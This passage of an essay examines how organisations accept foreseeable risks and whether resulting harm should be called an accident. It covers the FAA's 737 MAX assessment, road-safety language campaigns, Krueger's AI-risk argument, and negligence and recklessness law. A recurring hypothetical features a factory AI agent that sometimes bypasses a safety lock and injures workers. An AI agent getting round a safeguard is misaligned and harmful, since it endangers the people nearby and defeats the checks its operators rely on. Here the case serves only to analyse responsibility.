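- One pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated wrongly.
- A crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

On these assumptions, the FAA projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the assessment on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

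Sources differ on whether the projection of 15 crashes allowed for the emergency directive. The committee's press release mentioned only a flaw "left uncorrected", while its final report says that the projection held even with the directive in force. The final report is probably right, because AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) says the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 could comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The FAA was therefore projecting 15 crashes even if its instructions to pilots worked almost every time. The directive came almost four weeks before the assessment, although The Columbian describes it as a response to the projection, because the FAA's rules require at least a directive when the figure is above 0.02.

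### What risk did the FAA accept?

The FAA did not decide to put up with 15 crashes. It decided to let a much smaller fleet fly for about eight months. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean

4,800 × 30 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 9,400

years of flying by one aircraft for each crash. The worldwide fleet had reached 387 by the time of the second crash. Even a fleet of that size would have had only about a 3% chance of a fatal crash between 3 December and the end of July. The chance might be twice as high if many of the 4,800 aircraft joined the fleet late or left it early, since the same number of crashes would then come from less flying.

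Whether 3% is a lot depends on whose risk it is. Ladkin's *Definitions and Terminology* separates individual risk, the expected harm to one person, from societal risk, the expected harm to everyone. Suppose each aircraft made 2,000 flights a year. A passenger who took ten MAX flights a year would have had about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of dying in such a crash, which HSE would consider broadly acceptable. But the chance that a fleet of 387 would have a crash in a given year was about 4%, some 200 times HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 people at an industrial site. HSE warns that this limit may not suit very different types of risk, and an airline fleet may be one of them. Still, the comparison shows that a risk can alarm a regulator even when it is trivial to each passenger.

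HSE makes the same point about railway disasters, where the average risk to each person can be low even though society finds the total risk unacceptable. An official who accepts a risk on behalf of many people therefore can't look only at the risk to each person.

### What the procedure got right and wrong

The FAA did several things well. Within five weeks of the first crash, it had estimated the danger and put an alarming figure in writing, decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS, and given pilots instructions for the meantime. If the agency had treated the crash as a freak event and never done the calculation, Congress would have had much less to criticise.

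Aerospace America reports that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, defended not grounding the aircraft because the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by ProgramBusiness, says an FAA spokesman argued that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach.

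The analysis was optimistic about how quickly pilots would react. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had told the FAA. So the FAA probably didn't know that a test pilot had failed to achieve the reaction time it was relying on.

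The figure of 1 in 100 may have been little better than a guess. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian about a similar analysis of a different failure. He had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The projected number of crashes is proportional to the figure, so if 1 crew in 10 responded wrongly, the FAA's projection of 15 crashes would become about 154. The chance of a crash before the end of July would rise from about 3% to about 25%.

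The operating record should also have worried the FAA. The MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months before the first crash, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft by then. It had therefore flown fewer than 340 aircraft-years with one crash, while the FAA's assumptions implied one crash in about 9,400 aircraft-years. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, especially when it is the reason for the analysis. But on the FAA's assumptions, there was only about a 1% chance of a second crash by 10 March, when one occurred. Overly optimistic assumptions are a more plausible explanation than very bad luck.

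The temporary safeguard, the emergency directive, was also of the weakest kind because it was a procedure. MIL-STD-882E, which does not bind the FAA, ranks procedures last among ways to reduce a risk. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that pilots are "part of the system". He was right, so a regulator needs evidence about how pilots behave when a system they barely know about malfunctions near the ground.

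It is also unclear who at the FAA accepted the risk. The board in Seattle saw the number. Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, agreed that the FAA had decided the changes to MCAS could wait, but he said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. The FAA refused to tell the committee which of its senior leaders had known about the analysis. Under the military matrix, by contrast, a catastrophic mishap that will happen several times in the life of a fleet is a high risk, and the most senior procurement official has to sign for it.

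Boeing also had a written standard, which appears in a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020). Under one criterion, an issue was a safety problem if it made a catastrophic event more likely than one in a billion per flight, unless the chance of such an event over the rest of the fleet's life was below 10%. Boeing's safety board concluded that the MAX met this criterion because a crew might respond wrongly to a sensor error. This conclusion replaced a less specific decision from 6 November 2018. Whether to stop flying was a separate decision, and the aircraft stayed in service.

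An acceptance that depends on a deadline should also be reviewed if the deadline slips or more people become exposed. In late November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks, but the FAA expected it by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same defect between the two crashes, and the MAX was still grounded when the committee reported in September 2020. A sensible rule would have tied the acceptance to a fixed date and a fixed number of aircraft.

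Congress later ordered an independent review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations, although the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel. The Columbian reports that the panel found only one recognised expert in the method at the FAA. The panel wanted guidance on how uncertain inputs affect the results, research into how crews actually perform, and independent review of analyses after significant incidents. These changes would have made the 1 in 100 figure easier to challenge, but someone would still have had to decide how large a risk of a crash to accept.

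### The people exposed to the risk

Accepting a risk properly requires a record, a named person who takes responsibility, a standard to compare the risk with, and a review when new evidence arrives. An official can meet all four requirements without consulting anyone who might get hurt.

The US military comes closest to asking the people exposed to a risk for their consent, since a representative of the users has to agree before it accepts a serious or high risk. But a bystander who lives next to a firing range is not a user. In Britain, HSE defines a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with for certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. It adds that this does not mean everyone would agree to take the risk or have it imposed on them.

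It is sometimes possible to trace how society came to accept a risk. HSE's limit for disasters goes back to a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The residents had political representation, though none of them had a veto. People who flew on the MAX that winter had less say, because the FAA's projection became public only in December 2019, too late for them to consider it when choosing a flight.

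The factory's workers could at least learn about the danger. With 200 injuries a year among 10,000 workers, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being injured in a year. Some might accept this for higher pay, but others might stay only because they can't find another job. When the company signs off on the risk, it does so for both groups without distinguishing between them. The problem is worse if the company also chooses the standard, as AI developers often do, because then the same organisation decides what is tolerable, measures the risk and saves money by accepting it.

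A signature is good evidence of the signatory's state of mind, because an executive at the factory who signs a document predicting 200 injuries can hardly claim later to have been unaware of the risk. Whether the risk was justified is a separate question, and even a low risk may be unjustified. In the late 1990s, a person in Great Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of being killed by a gas fire, a gas explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. HSE still took firm action against landlords who saved money by skipping simple safety checks and put their tenants in greater danger.

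## The view that foreseeable harm should not be called an accident

Safety engineers would call the factory's 200 injuries accidents even after an executive had signed off on them. Doctors and road-safety officials have argued for decades that people should not use the word for predictable harm. In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger made a similar case about AI developers.

### The campaigns against the word

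On 8 June 1997 Ricardo Martinez, the doctor who ran the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), launched a campaign called "Crashes Aren't Accidents". In his proclamation, he described crashes as "predictable, preventable events" and complained that the word "accident" makes them seem to lie outside human control. The agency stopped using the word in publications, speeches and dealings with the press, and produced stickers, lapel pins and paper clips for supporters. Pamela Anikeeff described the campaign in the agency's newsletter, and a page on a cycling-law website, *Was that an accident, or a crash?*, reproduces her article.

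NHTSA renamed its Accident Investigation Division and two databases (Automotive News, 1997). It replaced "Accident" with "Analysis" in one database's name and with "Automotive" in the other's, so both could keep their initials. By September, two other agencies in the Department of Transportation had also dropped the word "accident", as Reagle told journalists in *A Crash is Not an Accident* (1997).

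The British Medical Journal (BMJ) followed in June 2001, when Davis and Pless announced in *Accidents are not unpredictable* (2001) that the journal was banning inappropriate uses of the word "accident". They had found the word in 1,559 BMJ articles from the previous five years, in phrases such as "playground accidents" and "medical accidents". They left editors some discretion and struggled to find a general replacement, even suggesting "injidents". Two weeks later, a note in the journal, *Politically correct* (2001), acknowledged many online responses berating the BMJ for political correctness. Pless later recalled, in the BMJ piece *NYPD joins in banning the A word*, that many editors had neglected the ban.

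The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook guides many American journalists, took a more limited step in April 2016. In a new entry, it generally accepts "accident" for collisions but advises journalists to avoid the word when somebody claims or proves negligence, because it "can be read by some as a term exonerating the person responsible". In Streetsblog USA's *Associated Press Cautions Journalists That Crashes Aren't Always Accidents* (2016), a campaigner calls this a big win.

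Vermont DMV's *Crash Not Accident* gets the AP's rule backwards. It describes the rule as a recommendation to use other words "at least until culpability is proven", but proof of negligence is one of the AP's two reasons for avoiding "accident". Merriam-Webster's *What Is an Accident?* (2016) rejects the advice, saying that the dictionary's editors would not object to the word in cases of negligence.

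By NHTSA's reasoning, none of the factory's 200 injuries is an accident, because the company can predict the total and knows how to halve it. But a journalist who followed the AP's policy could call all of them accidents until an injured worker alleged negligence.

### How a word could do harm

The campaigners' argument has three steps, though few of them set out all three:

1. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have known the harm was coming, or could have stopped it.
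2. People who believe this place less blame on whoever caused the harm.
3. When there is less blame, there is less pressure to prevent the next case.

Martinez skipped the second step, going directly from a belief that crashes are beyond human control to a lack of resources for preventing them. The AP's guidance is only about blame. The New York police had the same concern in 2013, when their commissioner wrote that "accident" had sometimes given the false impression that nobody was at fault. Street-safety groups that lobbied the AP took the third step, saying in Streetsblog NYC's *Help TA and Families for Safe Streets Convince the AP* (2015) that treating preventable tragedies as accidents erodes the public and political will to change anything.

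A better argument doesn't depend on any of these steps. Davis and Pless took it from Evans, who wrote in the BMJ in 1993 that "crash" describes what an observer sees, while "accident" also seems to explain why it happened, without any evidence. Suppose an AI agent injures a worker and the company announces an accident the next day. By saying "accident" instead of "injury," the company has implied an explanation before anyone has investigated the cause.

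This is a good reason to avoid the word at the start of an inquiry, but it doesn't show that the word is wrong once investigators have established that nobody intended the harm. The replacement terms may also be no better than "accident" at showing whether the harm was foreseen. Davis and Pless recommended a framework from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that sorts injuries by mechanism and by intent (unintentional, self-inflicted, inflicted by someone else or undetermined). A worker's injury from the factory's agent would presumably be classed as unintentional, whether the company had expected 200 such injuries or none.

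The campaigners' test, that an event was predictable and preventable, also covers too much. Davis and Pless accepted that earthquakes and lightning strikes may seem like bad luck, but added that people can often predict them and stay away from dangerous places. By that standard hardly anything is an accident. Even a careful ambulance service has predictable crashes, and it could prevent them all by not sending out ambulances. If nobody may call those crashes accidents either, then refusing to use the word for a careless company's crashes no longer distinguishes that company from a careful one.

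### Krueger's argument about AI

People who discuss catastrophic risks from AI often sort them into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued on the online forum LessWrong that neither word describes what is likely to go wrong. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.)

Krueger thought that calling a catastrophe an "accident" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy a dangerous system. He wrote that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. Calling it "misuse" overstates their intent, because it suggests that somebody set out to do harm and the technology did what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world. The typical developer he described is somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large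 personal benefit.

Krueger's argument needs two different accusations, that developers knew about a fault and that they should have known about it. If only known faults counted, developers could avoid blame by not looking for them. Krueger addressed this by saying that failing to predict the particular way a system fails is no excuse.

He put the accusation about knowledge most sharply in a reply further down the page: "A known side-effect is not an accident." This sounds right for effects that are sure to happen, such as the noise from a motorway, which nobody would call an accident. But the motorway's builders also know that people will crash on it, and most people would call at least some of those crashes accidents. Each injury at the factory is like a crash, while a whole year's injuries taken together are more like the noise. Krueger's sentence is therefore most convincing when a developer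 is deciding whether to release a product on a large scale.

Krueger later added that he objected more to the dichotomy than to either word. This point persuaded some of his critics. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the two categories leave cases out. For example, if two countries at war both use advanced AI systems and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their designers intended, yet Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

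### The replies

Byrnes nevertheless rejected the claim that calling something an accident absolves anyone, because people get blamed for accidents all the time. He imagined a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also pointed to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. President Carter named the inquiry into it the Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, and it assigned plenty of blame.

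Olivier Coutu, another participant, answered that a child who breaks a vase says "it was an accident" to escape blame. Byrnes agreed that the child is asking for less blame than for breaking it on purpose. But parents who reply "you should have been more careful" are blaming the child while accepting that it was an accident. Both participants therefore agreed that calling harm an accident brings less blame than calling it deliberate, but Krueger's charge holds only if listeners also conclude that nobody was careless. Coutu added that he could not think of any event he would call an accident.

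Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that separates misalignment from mistakes, thought the meaning of "accident" depends on the subject. When a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds to him more like an accusation. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He found "structural", Krueger's preferred description of most AI risk, more forgiving because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that if people don't talk about structure, they will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the competition and other incentives that make developers less careful.

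John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, associates "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", and thinks this is how it usually works in engineering. Krueger had complained about an obvious risk that nobody took seriously enough. Wentworth pointed out the difference in wording, and Seb Farquhar explained that it matters because an obvious risk can lead to harm without negligence, whereas the cases Krueger had in mind involve negligence. The factory company fitted one safeguard against the bypass, and the dispute is over whether that was taking the risk seriously enough.

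These replies show that well-informed people can say "accident" without excusing anyone. Krueger gave his best answer when Byrnes asked whether he would still object if "accident" were replaced, in everything he objected to, with "incident" that the people who ran the system had not specifically intended and desired. Krueger said he would, because people who use the word "accident" often go on to reason as if it meant something stricter, such as unforeseen or unforeseeable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, moves from "unintended" to "unexpected". When a writer calls a harm an accident because nobody wanted it, readers can conclude that nobody foresaw it.

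Evan Murphy suggested saying "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that an engineer who heard about "recklessness risk" might not feel reckless and so conclude that the warning did not apply to them. He also worried that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of studying the properties of the AI system. His own objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people use it for things like broken plates.

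Bensinger's objection is sound when the labels are for research. An agent that bypasses a safety lock is equally dangerous whatever its developers feel, and the engineers who repair it need to know how the bypass works. The objection is weaker once somebody has been hurt and people want to know who was responsible. The factory company wrote down its prediction of 200 injuries, so an inquiry could learn much about what the company knew without asking anyone how they felt.

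### What people understand by "accident"

Deborah Girasek, whose 2023 review found that most people consider accidents preventable, had earlier tested the campaigners' first step. In the late summer and autumn of 1996, before NHTSA's campaign began, interviewers telephoned 943 American adults and asked what they usually thought when they heard the word "accident". *How members of the public interpret the word accident* reported that 94% thought of something not done on purpose and 83% of something preventable. Only 26% thought fate was in control, but 71% thought what happened could not have been predicted.

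The first step is therefore half right. Most people don't take "accident" to mean "unavoidable", which was NHTSA's fear, but most do take it to mean "unpredictable", which is close to Krueger's. The survey has limits, since only 35% of the households known to be eligible took part. The interviewers asked about car accidents, falls, drownings, fires, burns and poisonings, so Shah may still be right that people understand the word differently when a company's product fails.

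According to Girasek, members of the public can call something preventable but unpredictable because they think about individuals, while experts look at whole populations. Respondents who would call one worker's injury unpredictable might therefore agree that the factory's yearly injury total was predictable.

In two of the studies in Girasek's 2023 review, replacing "accident" with "injury" made no difference to how preventable people thought the events were. In a survey of 404 American parents, for example, 87% agreed that most accidents are preventable, and the choice of word did not affect their answers. In Girasek's *Public beliefs about the preventability of unintentional injury deaths*, respondents thought on average that 56% of "fatal accidents" were preventable, compared with 62% of deaths in motor vehicle crashes and 53% of deaths from falls. Campaigners would predict the gap between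 "fatal accidents" and crashes, but it may not come from the wording, because the two categories also cover different deaths.

Unlike these surveys, *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) measured blame. Its 999 participants each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a news story in which a driver hit a pedestrian. The first imitated ordinary coverage, the second made the driver the focus of the sentences, and the third presented the crash as part of a wider pattern, with statistics and a description of the road. The driver-focused text reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to Pedal Love's summary of the research, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020).

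This experiment supports the second step less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers changed more than one word. Hannigan (2021) explains in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* that the second version said "crash", made the driver the focus and stopped describing the vehicle as if it had acted by itself. Earlier linguistic research suggests that readers give more blame to whoever is the focus of a sentence. The change of focus might account for the whole effect, so the experiment can't show what the word "accident" contributed.

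When researchers repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 participants, the wording had a smaller effect. Changing it lowered the pedestrian's share of responsibility from 48.9% to 44.4% and raised the driver's from 43.5% to 48.1%. Adding contextual information lowered the pedestrian's share further, to 33.2%, and raised the driver's to 54.8%. This second drop in the pedestrian's share, about 11 percentage points, was roughly two and a half times the first.

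A single word can affect what people think happened. Nautilus' *Why Campaigns to Change Language Often Backfire* describes a 1974 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of cars colliding and asked how fast the cars were going. Those asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40 miles per hour on average, compared with 34 for those asked about cars that "hit" each other. But "smashed" describes a faster collision than "hit", whereas "accident" and "crash" may not differ as clearly in how much blame they imply.

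The German results suggest that the choice of noun in a report on the factory matters less than what else the company includes. Both "an accident injured a worker" and "an incident injured a worker" leave out that the company knew its agent could bypass the lock.

### Whether people call a foreseen side effect intentional

Krueger's remark about known side effects is partly a claim about how people classify harm, and philosophers have tested a similar claim. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme,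 and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although he foresaw both effects equally well and cared equally little about them.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill. He knows the enemy will kill some of the soldiers on the way and says he doesn't care. In this version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. When the same order took the soldiers out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early follow-up work, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with children.

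The surveys and experiments give Krueger some support. If nearly everyone takes "accident" to mean "not on purpose", and most people say that someone who knowingly causes a bad side effect does so intentionally, then most people should refuse to call such an effect an accident. Under the *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally. Engineers who define a mishap by unintentional harm may likewise be using "intentional" more narrowly than the public does.

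But the factory's case differs from Knobe's stories. His chairman and lieutenant both say they don't care, while the company has paid for a safeguard. The chairman is also told that the harm *will* happen. The lieutenant's position is closer to the company's, because he knows that some soldiers will die but not which ones. Knobe, however, asked whether the lieutenant had intentionally put soldiers in the line of fire, not whether he had intentionally killed them. By analogy, people might say that the company intentionally exposed its workers to the agent and still call each injury an accident, though Knobe did not ask anyone about the word "accident".

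In a reply to the philosophers Adams and Steadman, Knobe noted that they accepted the results but questioned their interpretation. People may call an act intentional because they already blame the person who did it. Across both experiments, blame averaged 4.8 out of 6 when the side effect was bad, and praise averaged 1.4 when it was good. Those who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise may explain why people call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones.

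If he is right, the campaigners' second step may reverse the actual order when the facts are clear. People would first decide how much to blame the company and then choose a word to match, so calling the harm an accident would not protect a company whose test results were public. This fits Shah's example, since the public learned a great deal about the 737 MAX and blamed Boeing whatever the crashes were called. The word probably has more influence on readers who know little else, such as those who see only a short notice from the developer.

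### Whether more blame means fewer injuries

Campaigners usually assert the third step without testing it. *The Global Challenge of Child Injury Prevention*, for example, attributes the historical neglect of prevention to the traditional view that children's injuries are random accidents. That is plausible, but the neglect could also have encouraged the view, because people who never see anyone prevent an injury may conclude that nobody can.

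The third version of Goddard and colleagues' story offers some evidence. Its readers put more of the blame on the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to the street. *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), the researchers' article for journalists, therefore recommends including data, preferably local, on the number of crashes, injuries or deaths. The experiment measured only what people said they supported, and nobody in it had to pay for a safer street. It also suggests that people can become more supportive of prevention without deciding who is at fault.

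Persuading people that injuries are preventable can backfire. In her paper on the 1996 survey, Girasek cites research in which people were less willing to pay for government programmes to prevent deaths that the victims could have avoided. Other studies found that people see less need for strict regulation when they think a hazard is controllable. She also warns that slogans such as "injuries aren't accidents" may lead people to blame the victims, and notes that parents of drowned children in Arizona often face such blame.

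These effects depend on the victim having had some control. A factory worker can't stop the agent from bypassing the lock, so anyone who learns that the injury was preventable has good reason to consider whether the company is responsible. Campaigners have a stronger case against calling this injury an "accident" than they do with drownings or household falls, unless the company can persuade people that the worker was standing in the wrong place.

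Leveson's view that blame gets in the way of prevention is harder to reconcile with the campaign, but the two may apply at different times. The factory's directors might buy the second safeguard before anyone gets hurt because they fear blame, while its engineers might keep quiet after an injury about what they knew for the same reason.

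## The view that knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness

A court trying the factory's directors for a crime would ask what they knew about the risk and whether they had a good enough reason to take it. It would not have to decide whether the 200 injuries were accidents. A jury could be right to call the directors' decision reckless even if an investigator was also right to call a resulting injury an accident.

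In December 2007 a fire killed seven workers at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin. *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), a judgment of Italy's highest appeal court, lists the charges. One count attributed the deaths to an *infortunio sul lavoro*, a workplace accident, resulting from a failure to install safety equipment. The next charged the chief executive with voluntary homicide for the same deaths.

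The word "accident" matters in law when a statute uses it. In 1974 an employee of a New Zealand hospital raped a patient, and she sued the hospital. A new compensation law barred people from suing over accidents, so she argued that a deliberate crime couldn't be one. The High Court rejected her claim because the event was an accident from the victim's point of view, but this ruling had no bearing on the rapist's guilt.

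### The American criminal test

The *Model Penal Code* treats a person as reckless only if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarding it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

The Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) requires that the person "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk. A factory executive who signed the forecast of 200 injuries was aware of the risk. A director who never saw the test results may not have been, even if any competent director would have asked for them.

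The Code doesn't say how likely a harm has to be before the risk is substantial. Jurors consider both the nature and the degree of the risk, so a small chance of death may count for more than a large chance of a bruise. The factory's lawyers would point to the tiny chance of an injury on each task. The prosecutor would answer that the directors made one decision to run the agent all year, rather than a separate decision for each task.

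There is a good reason to charge the factory's directors with recklessness rather than with knowingly causing injury, even though their decision was practically certain to injure somebody and they could predict the yearly total almost exactly. The Code makes justification part of the definitions of recklessness and negligence, but not of knowledge. If a predictable yearly total were enough for knowledge, the managers of a careful ambulance service would need a separate defence to escape conviction. Treating such totals as a matter of recklessness lets a jury consider what the risk was for.

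It is harder to say what makes a risk unjustifiable. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting it, as conceding that there was no way to state this judgment "that does not beg the question in the last analysis". The jury has to weigh everything and decide whether to condemn the conduct, so a company can't work out in advance exactly where recklessness begins. The requirement of a gross deviation gives the company some protection, since a choice that reasonable people would disagree about is unlikely to count as one.

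The Code also makes recklessness the minimum a prosecutor must prove when a statute defines an offence without naming a state of mind. Negligence is enough only where a statute provides for it, and even then the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than a civil court would need. The Reporter defended punishing negligence by arguing that the threat of punishment gives people another reason to think before they act. Much the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to pay for tests.

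### R v G and the risk nobody noticed

English judges disagreed for two decades about whether a person could be reckless about a risk they had not thought of. Seneviratne's *Carry on Caldwell* describes the case that ended the disagreement. Two boys aged 11 and 12 went into the yard behind a shop, set fire to newspapers and threw them under a wheeled bin. The fire spread to the shop and neighbouring buildings and did about £1 million of damage. The boys said they had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete floor.

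The trial judge had to apply the test from *R v Caldwell*, in which a drunk man had set fire to a hotel. Under that test, a person who created an obvious and serious risk of damage was reckless if he recognised the risk and went ahead, or if he gave it no thought. The risk had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent adult, whatever the defendant's age. The jury convicted the boys, and the Court of Appeal held that it had no power to change the test.

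E-lawresources' *R v G & R* reports that the House of Lords quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell* in October 2003. Someone is now reckless about a result, such as damage to a building, only if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about.

Unlike the American Code, this test does not require the risk to be substantial and does not mention a gross deviation. As written, English law therefore makes it easier to convict someone who knew about a small risk and had a poor reason for taking it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness* found that English courts had variously described the ignored risk as significant, obvious, likely or merely possible. In 1978, the Law Commission of England and Wales said the law left open how great a risk the person had to be aware of.

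*R v G* was surely right about the boys. Under the old *Caldwell* test, as Seneviratne notes, a court had felt bound to treat a 14-year-old of below-average intelligence as reckless about a danger she would not have recognised however hard she thought. But a company, unlike a child, can hire testers, and if it doesn't know about an obvious fault, that may be because it chose not to look. Under *Caldwell*, a developer could have been reckless even if it never considered the fault, whereas a prosecutor today would have to show that somebody was aware of the risk.

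Even *Caldwell* did not clearly cover a person who considered the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none. A developer that ran a poor test and believed the reassuring result might not have been reckless under either rule.

### What the second safeguard costs

American civil law partly closes that gap. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, which also drafted the Model Penal Code. Its test of recklessness covers people who know of a risk or know facts that would make the risk obvious to someone else in their position. A developer who knows of alarming test results can therefore be reckless even without concluding that the system is dangerous.

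The *Restatement* also requires that the precaution the person left out would have been so slight a burden, compared to the size of the risk, that leaving it out shows indifference to the risk.

Judges have a well-known formula for the price at which ordinary negligence begins. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who was supposed to look after it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the precaution would cost. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

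*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

In the factory example, we assume that the injured workers come from an outside contractor, because American employees mostly can't sue their own employer for negligence. In exchange, they usually receive compensation from the employer whether or not it was at fault. The right-hand side of the formula is the $5 million of harm a year that the second safeguard would prevent.

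| Yearly cost of the second safeguard | Cost per injury prevented | Harm avoided per dollar spent | Leaving it out is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $80,000 | $0.63 | Not negligent |
| $4 million | $40,000 | $1.25 | Negligent |
| $50,000 | $500 | $100 | Negligent, and arguably reckless |

The safeguard's $8 million cost should be weighed against the $5 million of harm it would prevent, because the other half of the $10 million of harm that the agent still causes would happen anyway. Weighing the cost against the full $10 million would wrongly make the company negligent for not buying the safeguard.

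At $4 million the company has made a bad decision but not an outrageous one. It knew about the risk and should have spent the money, yet few people would describe $4 million a year as a slight burden, so the *Restatement*'s test for recklessness probably isn't met. An English court might be stricter, because *R v G* asks only whether it was unreasonable to take a known risk. (Under ALARP, a British inspector would probably insist on the safeguard even at $8 million.)

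The safeguard costs $50,000, the same amount the company assigns to a single injury, and could prevent 100 injuries. The conclusion holds even if the rate at which the agent bypasses the lock is quite uncertain. For a company with only 10,000 tests, the low estimate is that the safeguard would prevent $600,000 of harm a year, which is 12 times its cost. The company would need a reason other than money for not adding it, such as a reasonable fear that it would cause new failures. Without such a reason, "indifference" seems a fair description.

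### What the formula leaves out

Hand's formula does not include the state of mind of the person who left out the precaution. At $4 million, it gives the same result for a company that measured the bypass rate and a company that never tested its agent, provided that the second company should have known. The formula can therefore identify negligence, but identifying recklessness requires an extra condition about awareness.

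The formula also leaves out who pays and who gets hurt. If the company isn't negligent at $8 million, the contractor's workers may have to pay for their injuries themselves. An efficient decision can still be unfair, and jurors may react badly to seeing it written down, as they did in the litigation over the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank.

If the $50,000 figure covers medical bills and lost wages but not pain, it will make too many safeguards look too expensive. If the true cost of an injury were $90,000, the second safeguard would prevent $9 million of harm, and leaving it out would be negligent even if it cost $8 million.

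A practice can be careless even if most companies follow it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court still held that leaving it out was careless, because a receiver cost little compared to the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors also released agents that bypass safety locks.

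### The fire in Turin

Most countries in continental Europe have no separate category of recklessness. Giannini and Kwik (2023) explain in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* that criminal law in these countries recognises only intent and negligence, so lawyers have to put people who knowingly take risks into one or the other. Someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts that it may happen has *dolus eventualis*, the lowest form of intent. Someone who foresees the harm but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen is guilty of *conscious negligence*.

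The ThyssenKrupp case depended on this distinction. The company had decided to close its Turin works and move the equipment elsewhere. Shortly after midnight on 6 December 2007, a strip of steel on the annealing and pickling line rubbed against the machinery for several minutes and threw off sparks, which lit paper and oil that had built up on the floor. The flames reached a rubber hose full of high-pressure hydraulic oil and the hose burst. The oil formed a burning cloud that spread about 12 metres and engulfed the workers who had come to fight the fire with hand-held extinguishers.

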